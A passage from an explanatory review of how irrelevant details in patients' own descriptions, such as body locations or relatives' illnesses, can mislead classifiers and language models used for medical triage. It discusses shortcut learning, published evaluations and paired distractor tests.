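# Irrelevant detail in patient descriptions and its effect on language models used for medical triage

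## Triage from a patient's own words, and what makes a detail irrelevant

Medical triage means deciding how urgently each patient needs care and where they should go for it. Nurses and doctors have long done this in person or by telephone, and software now does part of it. A patient types a description of the problem into a phone, and a language model (a program that has learned to handle words from large amounts of text) suggests how soon the patient needs care and which kind of doctor should give it. In November 2025, China's National Health Commission and four other authorities proposed that hospitals use AI for appointment scheduling, triage and pre-diagnosis, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025).

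Patients do not write like clinicians. A lay description, meaning an account in everyday words that no clinician has edited, may take in a cousin's diagnosis and a grumble about the waiting list along with the symptom. Suppose a patient writes:

> An itchy rash has spread across my chest. My father had heart surgery.

The rash is a matter for a dermatologist. But "chest" and "heart surgery" are words that heart patients use, and a model that gives them too much weight may send this patient to cardiology. The father's operation is a distractor here: a detail that should not change the referral in this case. (In writing about exams the same word means a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, which is a different thing.)

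### Urgency and specialty

Triage involves two decisions. The first is urgency, or whether the patient needs care within minutes, days or weeks. The second is specialty referral, or which medical specialty or hospital department the patient should go to. A man with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance, while a woman whose doctor heard a faint murmur at a routine check can wait for an appointment, though both may end up seeing a cardiologist.

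*An AI-Powered Approach for Medical Specialty Triage Using Natural Language Processing* (Chahid, Chahid and colleagues, 2026) describes how hospital staff first decide how urgent a case is and then choose a specialty, which is hard when symptoms overlap. Many emergency departments rate urgency with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. Specialty has no common scale because every hospital has its own list of departments.

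Some recent evaluations score urgency and choice of clinic separately. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, published in February 2026, tested seven general-purpose large language models (LLMs) on the records of 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki, Greece. It measured how often the models agreed with the doctors' ESI levels and, separately, how often they named the right clinic. DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best on urgency, matching the doctors' level in 61.7% of cases. Newer versions of both models have since been released.

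The rubric of *TeleMedBench* (2026), a benchmark of online consultations, likewise has separate entries for urgency and department. Telling the patient only to "see a doctor" gets its own label because it names no department. If an answer names a different department from the reference, it still counts as a match to the patient as long as that department fits the complaint and can do what the visit requires. Tests for distractors need a similar allowance, or they will count a reasonable second choice as an error.

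A distractor can affect the choice of department and the urgency rating separately. The father's surgery might send the patient with the rash to cardiology without raising the urgency, while a frightened tone might raise the urgency but leave the patient with dermatology. Either error can go unnoticed if triage is scored with a single accuracy figure.

### Who chooses the specialist

In most rich countries a general practitioner (GP) has a large say in the choice of specialty. Health economists call this gatekeeping, which the OECD's *Incentivising patient pathways in outpatient care* defines as GPs or other primary care doctors controlling access to specialist care. In more than three quarters of OECD countries, patients mostly reach a specialist through a GP, according to *OECD-Studie* (2026), a press release from Zi, the German research institute that funded the OECD's review. The OECD's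 *Does a strong primary care system improve performance?* lists the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Australia and Norway among the countries with strong gatekeeping, and Austria, Greece, Japan and Korea among those that report none.

Patients in China usually choose which type of specialist to see. Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic medical specialty classification based on patients’ description of their symptoms*, explain that the country has few GPs, so most people go straight to a hospital and register with a specialist. A triage nurse at the hospital can point them to a department, but the many patients who now book online usually have nobody to ask.

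So the consequences of a bad suggestion depend on where the patient is. In Utrecht, a GP hears the patient's story before a specialist does, and can ignore a chatbot's suggestion to see a cardiologist. In Guangzhou, the patient may book the specialist the chatbot suggested and discover the mistake only at the clinic, having lost time and perhaps delayed treatment.

It is uncertain how often patients choose wrongly on their own. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *The Use of Smartphone-Based Triage to Reduce the Rate of Outpatient Error*, counted wrong registrations at a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou for six months before and six months after it added symptom-based guidance to its booking app. Wrong registrations fell from 0.68% of outpatient visits to 0.12%, but the guidance probably did not cause the whole drop. The study had no control group, and patients who booked after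 consulting the guidance accounted for only 9% to 17% of daily visits, depending on the month. A tool used by so few patients could hardly have removed four fifths of the errors unless those patients were the ones most likely to err.

Patients using the Guangzhou app picked symptoms and answered set questions, which left little room to mention details such as a father's heart surgery. Newer systems accept free text, so patients can include whatever they think is worth mentioning.

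A patient's own account is also harder to process than a medical record. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the "Internet Plus Health Care" Mode Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, built a triage system for Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai that picks out symptoms and body locations from a patient's words, translates them into standard medical terms and recommends one of 79 departments. The median medical record named four symptoms, and the median patient's account named one. Of the symptoms the software extracted, 84% were correct on medical records and 61% on spoken-style dialogue. For body locations, the figures were 78% and 63%. Because a typical account names only one symptom, the software has little other information to weigh against an irrelevant body part or a relative's illness.

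To imitate patients' accounts, Yang and colleagues trained a version of the system on hospital records from which they had dropped symptoms at random. This makes a record as sparse as a patient's account, but it adds none of the asides that patients include. They also compared the system with triage nurses on 306 real patients. The nurses' first choice of department was right for 92.1% of the patients, and the system's was right for 90.5%. However, staff collected and entered the symptom information, so the system probably received little of what the patients said in passing.

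### Trained classifiers

Two main kinds of software turn a lay description into a referral. One is a classifier, a model that chooses one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on many descriptions labeled with the correct specialty, adjusting its internal numbers until its choices match the labels as often as possible.

Mao and colleagues built a typical one, now of mostly historical interest. They gathered 48,128 Chinese patient descriptions from two health websites, each with one of eight specialties as its label. Their program splits a description into words, drops punctuation and very common words, and keeps at most the first 50 words that remain. Four methods then work on the text side by side:

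- TF-IDF, a word-counting formula, gives a word a high score if it is frequent in this description and rare in the others.
- A long short-term memory network (LSTM) goes through the words in order and carries information forward from earlier words to later ones.
- A convolutional network (TEXT-CNN) looks for telling short runs of neighbouring words.
- BERT, a transformer model from 2018, represents each word in the light of the words on both sides of it.

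Each method produces ten numbers, and a final layer converts all forty into a probability for each specialty. This hybrid chose the labelled specialty for 93.5% of descriptions, compared with 90.5% for BERT alone, 88.7% for the convolutional network and 81.3% for the LSTM.

Those percentages depend on how the descriptions were labelled. Website staff or hospital triage nurses had assigned a specialty to each description, and a doctor from that specialty then checked it. If the doctor disagreed, the researchers sought further advice, and they discarded the case if the disagreement continued. This made the labels more reliable, but it also removed descriptions that doctors found hard to place, which a working system would still have to process. The accuracy figures also don't show that the classifier always picks one of its eight specialties, so it cannot report that a patient needs an ambulance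 or that a description is too thin to judge.

Developers still build classifiers this way. Chahid and colleagues trained several relatives of BERT on 97,309 questions from online health forums, with 13 specialties as labels. The best model reached a weighted F1 score of 92.91%. F1 combines the share of a model's choices for a specialty that are correct with the share of that specialty's cases it finds. The researchers also charted the most typical words for each specialty, which for cardiology included "heart", "chest" and "pressure". They took these distinct vocabularies as a sign that the data suited the task. Such words suggest the right specialty for most patients, but the wrong one for the patient with the rash.

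### Instructed language models

An LLM doesn't need a training set of referrals. A developer gives it instructions in ordinary language along with the patient's words, and it outputs text. Unlike a plain classifier's output, that text can include follow-up questions.

*CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind on a nationwide Russian telehealth platform. Fixed rules guide the conversation from greeting to questions to referral, and GigaChat, a Russian LLM, does most of the language work. To choose a specialist, the system first asks the LLM for several possible diagnoses. A separate request then matches each diagnosis with a specialist, and the LLM writes a short explanation for the patient. In one sample dialogue, a patient has pain at the back of the head, and the system suggests a general practitioner for a headache arising from the neck and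 a neurologist for a degenerative condition of the neck. In a design like this, a distractor can introduce an error at the diagnosis step. If the father's surgery leads the LLM to list a heart condition, the next step will correctly match that condition with a cardiologist.

In the system's first pilot, at the end of 2024, patients began 1,534 consultations, and 62% of these ended with a possible diagnosis and a recommended specialist. The average consultation took 2 minutes 13 seconds. In an accompanying survey, 18% of users called the consultation fully useful and 55% partly useful, while 31% thought the system had asked too few questions. A second pilot included 55,856 dialogues, of which 55% led to a referral.

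The accuracy figures come from a separate set of 360 chats. In half of them, two doctors played patient and physician from a script. In the other half, an actor played the patient and CLARITY asked the questions. Seven experts then named suitable specialists for every chat. CLARITY's first choice matched an expert's first choice 77% of the time. Shaposhnikov and colleagues report 96% for the top three suggestions under a generous rule, which counts a success whenever any of the system's three specialists appears among an expert's three. They also write that the system surpasses human precision at first-attempt routing, but they give no human score on the same chats.

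The referral figures don't cover emergency detection, which is handled by a separate part of CLARITY that performs much worse. On 682 physician-labelled chats, the detector found 49% of the emergencies, and 72% of its alerts were genuine. The operators chose this setting because every alert brings in a doctor and may send an ambulance. They rely on a standard questionnaire about warning signs to catch what the detector misses.

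Shaposhnikov and colleagues say that they did not follow what happened to patients afterwards and did little testing on rare diseases or ambiguous complaints. Neither they nor Mao and colleagues ran a paired test, which gives a model the same case with and without a distractor and compares the answers. A system could score 93% on ordinary descriptions and still fail on most of those that mention a relative's heart, if such descriptions are uncommon.

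### When a detail is irrelevant

It is tempting to draw up a list of irrelevant details and have the software skip them. This cannot work, because a detail is irrelevant only in relation to the rest of the story and to the decision at hand. Write *d* for the detail, *x* for the rest of the description and *S* for a specialty. Then *d* is irrelevant to *S*, given *x*, when

**P(S | x, d) = P(S | x)**

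in competent clinical judgment. The right-hand side is the probability, for a good clinician who knows only *x*, that *S* is the right place for this patient. The left-hand side is that probability once the clinician has learned *d* as well. If learning *d* makes no difference, *d* is irrelevant to *S*. To be irrelevant to the referral as a whole, it must make no difference for any specialty on the list.

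Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the rest of the patient's description. If a patient reports an itchy rash across the chest, a clinician who learns that the patient's father had heart surgery still thinks of dermatology. If the patient instead says "My chest hurts when I climb stairs," the same detail makes cardiology more likely, because heart disease runs in families. The father's surgery would also become relevant if the patient with the rash added that their chest feels tight on the stairs.

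Strict equality is a little too strict in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinician would give dermatology 96% for the rash alone and 95% after hearing about the father. The equation fails, but the patient should still see a dermatologist. For testing, it is more useful to call a detail irrelevant if it shouldn't change the choice. This covers every detail that satisfies the equation and some that narrowly fail it.

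The words "in competent clinical judgment" matter as much as the equation. People who use the word "chest" when they write to a hospital are more likely than others to need a cardiologist, so P(cardiology | "chest") is higher than P(cardiology). That correlation stops being useful once the reader knows that the patient is describing an itchy rash on the chest. A model that applies it anyway makes the error in question, even though the correlation holds for patients in general.

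Clinicians do not always agree. Mao and colleagues had to discard disputed cases, and Yang and colleagues called in a third doctor when two could not agree on a department. A tester has to ask several clinicians whether a detail is irrelevant before adding it to a case, because a change in the model's answer proves little if they disagree.

Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on the list of departments. Xinhua Hospital has 79 departments, 19 of them paediatric, and a detail that makes no difference to the choice between paediatrics and cardiology may well determine which of the 19 a child should visit.

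### Three things a body part can do

Body locations show why a fixed rule for deciding which details are irrelevant fails. Whether symptoms are in one calf or both can determine how urgent a case is. Pain and swelling in one calf may mean a blood clot in a deep vein, which needs prompt attention, while soreness in both calves the day after a long run is probably just muscle soreness.

The location of the rash is irrelevant to triage, because the patient belongs in dermatology whether the rash is on the chest, the back or the knees. The location can still help a dermatologist diagnose the rash.

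The location of a symptom can also mislead, because the heart sometimes causes pain in the arm. When a patient writes that their left arm aches on every walk uphill and stops aching at rest, a careless reader thinks of orthopaedics. The chief complaint, the reason for the visit as the patient first states it, is arm pain. The decisive complaint, the symptom or combination of symptoms that settles the referral, is arm pain that starts with effort and stops with rest, which points to the heart. The arm is relevant because a clinician uses it as evidence, but it would be a mistake to assume that the illness is in the arm.

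A program that deleted every body part would therefore lose the calf and the arm in order to save the rash.

### The kinds of incidental detail

Most distractors in lay descriptions fall into a few kinds. Each sentence in the middle column below could follow the complaint of an itchy rash on the chest without changing the referral. The right-hand column gives a situation in which similar words would be relevant.

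| Kind of detail | Added to the itchy rash | Where it would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Body location | "It's worst over my breastbone." | Pressure behind the breastbone during exercise |
| Another person's illness | "My father had heart surgery." | Chest pain on climbing stairs |
| Medical words used figuratively | "I nearly had a heart attack when I saw it." | A patient who really had a heart attack in March and is now short of breath |
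| Unrelated history | "I broke my wrist skiing ten years ago." | New pain and stiffness in the same wrist |
| Tone and typing | "PLEASE help im so scared!!" | Sudden attacks of terror, where fear is itself the complaint |

The line between relevant and irrelevant details is less clear than a table can show. Other people's illnesses are often relevant. If the patient's son has the same itch, the cause may be something that spreads by contact, such as scabies. In a hospital with an infectious disease department, that could shift some of the probability from dermatology to that department. Chahid and colleagues found that patients' questions to these two specialties use very similar words, so a classifier would have difficulty separating them anyway. The patient's own history needs even more care. "I had heart surgery last month" may be relevant to a rash, despite its similarity to the sentence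 about the father, because people leave hospital after heart surgery with new medicines, which can cause rashes.

Unlike the other kinds of irrelevant detail, tone and typing habits, such as writing in capital letters, usually do not suggest a specialty like cardiology or orthopaedics. Any effect they have is therefore more likely to be on the urgency rating, or on whether the model tells the patient to seek care at all.

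## Why a model can follow the body part instead of the complaint

A model that sends a patient with an itchy chest rash to cardiology may have taken the word "rash" into account but given too much weight to the link between "chest" and cardiology. That link is hard to remove through training because it holds for patients in general.

### Why location words predict the specialty

Many hospital departments are named after an organ or a region of the body. *Mapping anatomical related entities to human body parts*, a paper on finding body parts in hospital discharge summaries, groups the parts by position rather than function, partly because position fits how hospitals arrange their departments. The ears, nose and throat have little in common as organs, but they are close together and share a department. So a word for a body part is a strong clue to which department a patient was sent to, and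 any program that learns from past referrals will pick this up.

Narrow training data further strengthen the link between body part and department. *An intelligent medical guidance and recommendation model driven by patient-physician communication data* describes a model that recommends departments, built on 16,935 complaints from Good Doctor, a large Chinese health site. The complaints cover only nine diseases and eight departments. Cataracts and myopia are the only eye diseases, and rhinitis is the only nose disease. A program could choose the right department for most of these eye and nose patients from the body part alone. Its training data would include few eye symptoms that belong in another department, such as double vision from a nerve disease.

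Accuracy by department shows a similar pattern. Shi, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing efficiency and capacity of telehealth services with intelligent triage*, trained a neural network on chief complaints from Chinese hospital records, with 3,000 complaints from each of 20 departments. The network received the complaint and nothing else. Its average F1 score was 85.5%, but the departments differed widely:

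| Department | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Ophthalmology | 98.8% |
| Breast surgery | 98.4% |
| Dermatology | 98.0% |
| Cardiology | 84.6% |
| Paediatrics | 78.7% |
| Respiratory medicine | 72.6% |
| Oncology | 63.7% |

Ophthalmology and breast surgery each treat a body part that few other departments treat, while cardiology and respiratory medicine share the chest. Oncologists treat cancer anywhere in the body, and paediatricians take patients by age, which the network was not given. Dermatology has few locations of its own, but its patients are described with words like "itchy" and "rash", which are seldom needed for other departments' patients.

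The scores in this table don't show whether the network relied on body parts. A network that relied heavily on them would produce scores like these, but so would one that understood every complaint, because an eye complaint is easier to classify than the first vague signs of a cancer. Shi and colleagues attribute the low scores to complaints with less distinctive features, and they did not examine which words caused the network's errors.

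### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call the general problem shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as those of real use. In their simplest demonstration, a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use the objects' location and ignore their shape.

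At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures: go by the shape, go by the position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures favours shape over the other two, though a person would choose it without thinking. All three rules give the same answers on a test set with the same arrangement, so the results can't show which one the model learned.

A model could learn to refer patients to cardiology if they mention the chest, or if their symptoms sound like heart disease. The two rules agree for most patients. If a developer splits one hospital's descriptions at random into a training set and a test set, the rules will agree for most patients in both sets, so the developer can't tell from a high test score which rule the model has learned. The rules give different answers only for patients like one with a rash on the chest, or one whose left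 arm aches on every walk uphill.

Accuracy scores can favor a model that follows the body part and ignores the complaint. Suppose, as an invented example, that the two point to the same specialty in 97 of every 100 descriptions. A model that always follows the body part scores 97% but is wrong for all three of the other patients. A second model weighs the complaint properly but makes occasional mistakes of all kinds and scores 96%, so a developer who compares the two scores will pick the first model.

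The training pictures contained no star in the wrong corner, but real referral data contain some rashes on chests, and a model can learn from them. These cases are outnumbered, though, and collecting more data from the same source does not change the proportions. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that many shortcuts come from relationships that hold in the world, so they persist however large the dataset gets. Most heart patients do write about their chests, just as most cows in photographs stand on grass, and networks have failed to recognise cows on beaches.

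A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and used how common pneumonia was there to help make its predictions. A developer can crop the token out of an image, but can't simply remove "chest" from patients' messages, because the location of a symptom is sometimes real evidence.

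Most of the evidence in the 2020 article comes from image recognition and from networks trained on labelled examples. The article explains how a referral model could come to rely on location words, but its evidence does not show how strongly any current LLM does so.

### The rash in numbers

The example below uses the simplest kind of text classifier to show how a model can follow the body part instead of the complaint. The classifier stores a weight for each word and specialty, adds up the weights of the words in a description for each specialty, and turns the totals into probabilities. The example has invented weights and only two specialties.

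| Word | Dermatology | Cardiology |
|---|---|---|
| itchy | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| rash | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| chest | −0.5 | 2.6 |
| **Total** | **2.5** | **2.2** |

To get probabilities, the classifier raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each total and divides by the sum:

**P(dermatology) = e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + e^2.2) = 0.57**

The model correctly sends the patient to dermatology, but only by a small margin. Suppose the patient adds that their father had heart surgery, and this raises the cardiology total by 1.5. The probability of dermatology falls to 0.23, and the model sends the patient to cardiology. Deleting "chest" from the longer message raises the probability of dermatology to 0.87.

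| Description | Dermatology total | Cardiology total | P(dermatology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itchy rash, no distractors | 3.0 | −0.4 | 0.97 |
| With "chest" | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.57 |
| With the father's surgery | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.87 |
| With both | 2.5 | 3.7 | 0.23 |

Neither detail is enough to change the referral on its own. "Chest" shifts the gap between the two totals by 3.1 towards cardiology, which nearly eliminates dermatology's lead of 3.4. The father's surgery shifts it by only another 1.5, but that is enough to put cardiology ahead. Deleting either detail would restore the right answer, so the error can't be attributed to one of them alone. A test that records only the chosen specialty would count the second row as a success, even though one more sentence will change the answer.

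Where would a weight like 2.6 come from? During training, the classifier compares its probabilities with the correct label for each description and adjusts the weights of all the words in it:

**change in weight = learning rate × (target − probability)**

The target is 1 for the correct specialty and 0 for the others. Suppose a heart patient writes "my chest feels tight on the stairs". The rule raises the cardiology weights of "chest", "tight" and "stairs" by the same amount, regardless of their medical relevance. "Chest" keeps appearing in heart patients' messages, so its weight keeps growing. Once the classifier gives heart patients a probability close to 1, the bracket is close to zero and the weights barely change. By then the classifier has learned the shortcut, and training on heart patients' messages does not correct it.

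Training on a correctly labelled chest rash has the opposite effect. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the weights in the table, one such patient would raise the dermatology weights of "itchy", "rash" and "chest" by about 0.04 each and lower their cardiology weights by the same amount. The probability of dermatology for the same message would rise from 0.57 to 0.64. With enough such patients, the classifier can learn a weight for "rash" large enough to outweigh "chest".

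But this only helps patients who write "rash". Others will write that they have come up in bumps, or that their skin is driving them mad, and those phrases may be too rare in the training data for the classifier to give them much weight. People describe a rash in dozens of ways, but nearly everyone calls the chest "the chest". This may be one reason to expect more errors on lay descriptions than on clinicians' notes, which use a smaller vocabulary for complaints.

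### What a transformer changes

The classifier above is flawed because "chest" adds 2.6 to the cardiology score whether the patient's chest is painful or itchy. BERT and today's LLMs are transformers, neural networks in which a word's contribution depends on the words around it.

A transformer turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer updates a word's list with information from other words' lists, in proportions set by numbers called attention weights. After several layers, "chest" has different numbers next to "drawers" than it has next to "itchy". Similarly, the numbers for "surgery" can reflect that the surgery was the father's and took place in the past. A transformer can therefore treat the father's surgery as evidence when the patient has chest pain and as background when the patient has a rash, which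 a model with a fixed weight for each word could not do.

However, the layers do not discard any words. The model sets the attention weights by computing a relevance score for each word it can draw on, then applying the formula that turned totals into probabilities above. The weights add up to 1 and all are above zero, so each incidental word takes a share, though sometimes a tiny one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "rash" has a score of 4 and every other word has a score of 1. In a ten-word message, "rash" gets 69% of the attention. In a thirty-word message it gets 41%, even though none of the extra twenty words are about the skin. If training had given "rash" a score of 8, it would still get 97% in the longer message.

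This arithmetic covers one step in one layer, and a real model has many such steps. A large attention weight also does not prove that a word decided the answer. The example shows only that a transformer can almost completely ignore irrelevant words if training has produced the right scores, and that its design does not guarantee those scores.

Training may not produce the right scores. A developer who trains a transformer as a classifier supplies a description and a label, such as "dermatology", but does not mark the rash as the reason for the label or the father's operation as irrelevant. An LLM gets most of its training from predicting the next word in ordinary text, followed by further training on answers that people or other programs have judged. Judges may well mark down an answer that sends a rash to cardiology, but the low mark does not identify which sentence the model should have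 ignored.

A model may even learn from published medical writing to give irrelevant details too much weight. Case reports usually include a father's heart surgery because it is relevant, so a model trained on many of them could reasonably treat any family history as a hint. Patients also mention family history because they are worried or want to explain why they put off writing.

None of this makes the error inevitable. LLMs also learn from online health forums, where people ramble and doctors reply to the relevant complaint. Large models have been trained on many descriptions of rashes, on every part of the body, and most would probably handle an example as plain as this one. Network design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut with the stars and moons, because it looks for the same shapes everywhere in a picture.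 Transformers have no comparable guarantee against relying on body parts, so developers have to measure whether a particular model follows the location in a particular kind of case.

### How much direct evidence there is

No published study appears to have changed only the body-location words in patients' descriptions and measured the effect on the specialty a model chose. Error analyses of department classifiers in Chinese hospitals report how often a model confuses one department with another, but they do not trace the confusions to particular words. Mao and colleagues, for example, printed a full table of confusions for each of their models but did not analyse the wording of the misdirected descriptions. The account above is therefore a sound reason to expect the error in specialty referral, but nobody yet knows how common it is.

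The closest thing to direct evidence concerns medical history. In *Patient Triage and Guidance in Emergency Departments Using Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose a department for 264 simulated patients from 33 departments, three times each, in April and May 2024. Physicians had rewritten published Chinese case reports to resemble what a patient would say at registration, including past illnesses. GPT-4o chose acceptably 92.6% of the time. Physicians who reviewed the errors attributed 43.4% of them to too much reliance on the patient's history.

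Wang and colleagues give the example of a patient who had once had cancer of the cardia, the part of the stomach that joins the gullet, and who now complained of drowsiness and of hallucinations before falling asleep. GPT-4o recommended gastrointestinal surgery, as we would expect if the model gave more weight to the name of an organ than to the complaint.

Attributing the choice to the cancer is still an after-the-fact judgment. The researchers did not remove the cancer from the description and ask again, so they cannot show that GPT-4o would otherwise have chosen neurology or psychiatry. An old cancer can also be relevant, since some cancers spread to the brain, though that possibility would not normally be a reason to start with a stomach surgeon. And a patient's own history is more likely to mislead a model than a body part mentioned in passing, so the 43.4% figure is not a good estimate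 for location words.

### Which departments models confuse

Other studies show where models go wrong but not why. *CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hospital in which an LLM plays first the triage nurse and then the specialist. The paper compares nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on cases from medical journals across 24 departments. Every model chose the right department more than 90% of the time for eye, skin and mouth departments, but accuracy was between 60% and 80% for cardiology, gastroenterology and respiratory medicine.

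Zhu and colleagues credit the high scores to distinctive anatomical and visual features, which let a model succeed by "straightforward semantic pattern matching". Their example of a harder case is chest pain, which can come from the heart, the lungs or the digestive tract, and matching keywords can't show which. Consistent with this explanation, the models nearly always recognised that a case belonged to dermatology, but their accuracy in naming the skin disease was mostly only 40% to 50%.

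This is not a serious fault in itself, since a good triage nurse can also see that a rash belongs in dermatology without knowing which rash it is. The researchers inferred pattern matching from the scores, but did not remove the anatomical words to see whether the scores fell. The worst results were in haematology, nephrology and infectious diseases. The researchers attribute these to a different problem, which is that patients can report only fever or tiredness, while the decisive facts are in blood tests that nobody has done yet.

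Studies disagree even about dermatology. Shi and colleagues found it among the easiest departments, as did Zhu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues found it the hardest for GPT-4o of the nine departments with separate figures, at 79.6%, and suggest that a written description is a poor substitute for seeing the rash. Much of the disagreement may come from the different sources of the cases. Still, two studies that found dermatology easy are not enough to assume that skin complaints are safe from misdirection.

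Some triage errors cannot come from location words. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Medical Triage under Uncertainty*, tested a system built on the LLM DeepSeek-V3 with 3,360 cases from a Chinese medical website. After four rounds of questions, it chose the wrong main department in 10.4% of cases, and the right main department but the wrong subdivision in another 15.4%. It sent some internal medicine patients to surgery and some surgical patients to internal medicine. The body part doesn't distinguish these two departments, because a patient with abdominal pain may belong in either, depending on whether an operation is likely.

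The same system got only 30.0% of paediatric cases right, compared with 83.2% in internal medicine. It may be focusing on the organ involved and giving too little weight to the patient's age. For example, it might send a child with a cough to respiratory medicine when the child's age should have decided the department. Inconsistent labels could also produce this gap. Cheng and colleagues point out that hospitals classify the same symptom differently, so a headache may go to internal medicine in one and to neurology in another. If the reference answers come from many hospitals, some sensible choices will be counted as errors.

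*Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses how much of the shortfall is due to cases that nobody could place with confidence. The researchers started with 1,000 dialogues from an online referral service and removed those on which two physicians disagreed, along with others that failed their checks. That left 612 dialogues and 35 departments.

| Who chose the department | Correct |
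|---|---|
| Doctors | 87.2% |
| Nurses | 85.1% |
| GPT-5 | 79.7% |
| BERT classifier | 76.0% |
| People without medical training | 55.2% |

The physicians agreed on every case that remained, and doctors outscored GPT-5 by more than seven points, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain all of the model's errors. GPT-5 was also less than four points ahead of a small BERT classifier, so any extra understanding an LLM has of a patient's words made only a modest difference when the models had to work from a fixed text. In a second experiment, models could ask questions, and the LLMs improved from turn to turn. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main advantage of LLMs in referral is their ability to ask questions. Their results do not show how many of the errors, by GPT-5 or anyone else, involved a misleading body part.

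### Diseases that affect several organs

The location of a symptom should be most misleading when a disease causes symptoms in one organ but is treated by a different organ's specialists or by specialists who don't focus on a single organ. Rheumatologists treat many such diseases. In lupus, for instance, the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, and the patient may first notice trouble with the kidneys, heart or nerves.

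In *MeDxAgent*, Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) found errors of this sort in a diagnostic system of the same name, which asks a simulated patient up to 20 questions and then names a disease. They ran it with GPT-4o on 4,421 cases from 20 specialties. The disease it named belonged to the right specialty in 70.4% of all cases, 86.8% of ophthalmology cases and 83.0% of dermatology cases. When it got the specialty wrong in rheumatology cases, it chose diseases from cardiology, neurology and nephrology, naming a disease of one organ when the patient had a disease of the whole body.

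A model that follows the body part would behave like this, but there are more innocent explanations. Autoimmune diseases do present through the organs they damage, so a human doctor with the same facts might also think of the kidney first. Facts were also often missing. The simulated patient answered "I don't know" in 58% of the rounds because the case description did not contain what the system had asked about. The design of the system may also have contributed. It includes nine simulated specialists who each propose diagnoses, and the cardiologist's instructions ask for cardiovascular ones, so the candidates will include many organ-specific diseases whatever the patient says. MeDxAgent also names diseases rather than referring patients, so the 70.4% does not measure referral accuracy.

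Experiments with MeDxAgent suggest how a system that asks questions could get stuck on an early guess about an organ. Sanghvi and colleagues varied when the system began choosing questions to distinguish between its current candidate diagnoses. It reached the correct diagnosis in 52.8% of cases when it started at the tenth turn, but in 34.7% when it started at the second. The researchers connect this with anchoring, the tendency to hold on to a first impression. If that impression came from the word "chest", the next questions might all be about the heart, and the rest of the conversation would cover little else.

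Rare diseases pose a similar difficulty. Diagnosis often takes years, and a wrong first referral can add to the delay. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested referral directly in *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*. They gave 14 LLMs 629 cases and asked each model to choose the best specialty for a first visit from a list of 30. Accuracy ranged from 0.44 for a small reasoning version of Qwen3 to 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.5.

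Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, was also very consistent. Over five runs of the same case, an average of 97% of its answers matched its most frequent one, although 29% of all its answers were wrong. It therefore repeated most of its mistakes, and asking the same question again would seldom have exposed them. The model would behave this way if particular features of a case drew it to the wrong specialty, but also if it had a gap in its knowledge of rare diseases.

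For 551 of the cases, the researchers could also compare accuracy with the number of findings in the description. Average accuracy across the models was 0.72 for cases with one or two findings and 0.74 for those with 14 or more, with a dip in between. Distraction could explain the dip, since a few more findings bring in more organs, and each organ suggests its own specialty. Song and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. A single striking sign may point to one specialist, a moderate number of findings may involve several organ systems and leave the choice open, and a long list may hold enough information to settle it. They describe the pattern as a basis for hypotheses only. The cases also came from four collections with different diseases and specialties, so the groups with few and many findings may also have differed in other ways.

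The reference answers also leave some doubt. Many of the patients could properly have started with any of several specialties, and the researchers accepted any specialty on a list that two clinical reviewers had agreed on for each case. That is fair to the models, but a reasonable choice missing from the list would still count as wrong. People found the task hard too. On the 78 cases taken from published reports, the models averaged 0.60, three nurses 0.49, and three computer scientists with no medical training 0.46.

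These cases contained very little irrelevant detail. The models received edited summaries or lists of clinical findings, without the remarks about relatives and waiting lists that a patient might add. Even Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0.71 came from descriptions with most of the distractors already removed.

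## Testing a model by adding irrelevant sentences

A paired test shows how an irrelevant sentence affects a model's answer, because the two versions of each case differ only in that sentence. Suppose a model sends a patient with an itchy rash to dermatology, but to cardiology when the message also mentions their father's surgery. Either the added sentence or chance caused the change, and repeating the test can rule out chance.

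In a full test, the tester chooses cases with an agreed answer, writes distractors, asks clinicians to confirm that these don't change the answer, inserts them, runs each version several times and compares the results with and without them. Published studies have taken shortcuts at most of these steps, which affects how large the error looks. Nearly all of the studies use medical exam questions, in which a model names a disease or picks an option, so their method applies to specialty referral but their percentages don't.

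### The arithmetic test behind the method

The method came to medicine from school arithmetic. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 word problems and added one irrelevant sentence at a time. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the model must work out Jessica's age. The added sentence is about how old Claire's father was twenty years ago. The answer is still 24. (Jia and Liang had already used distracting sentences against reading-comprehension programs in 2017.)

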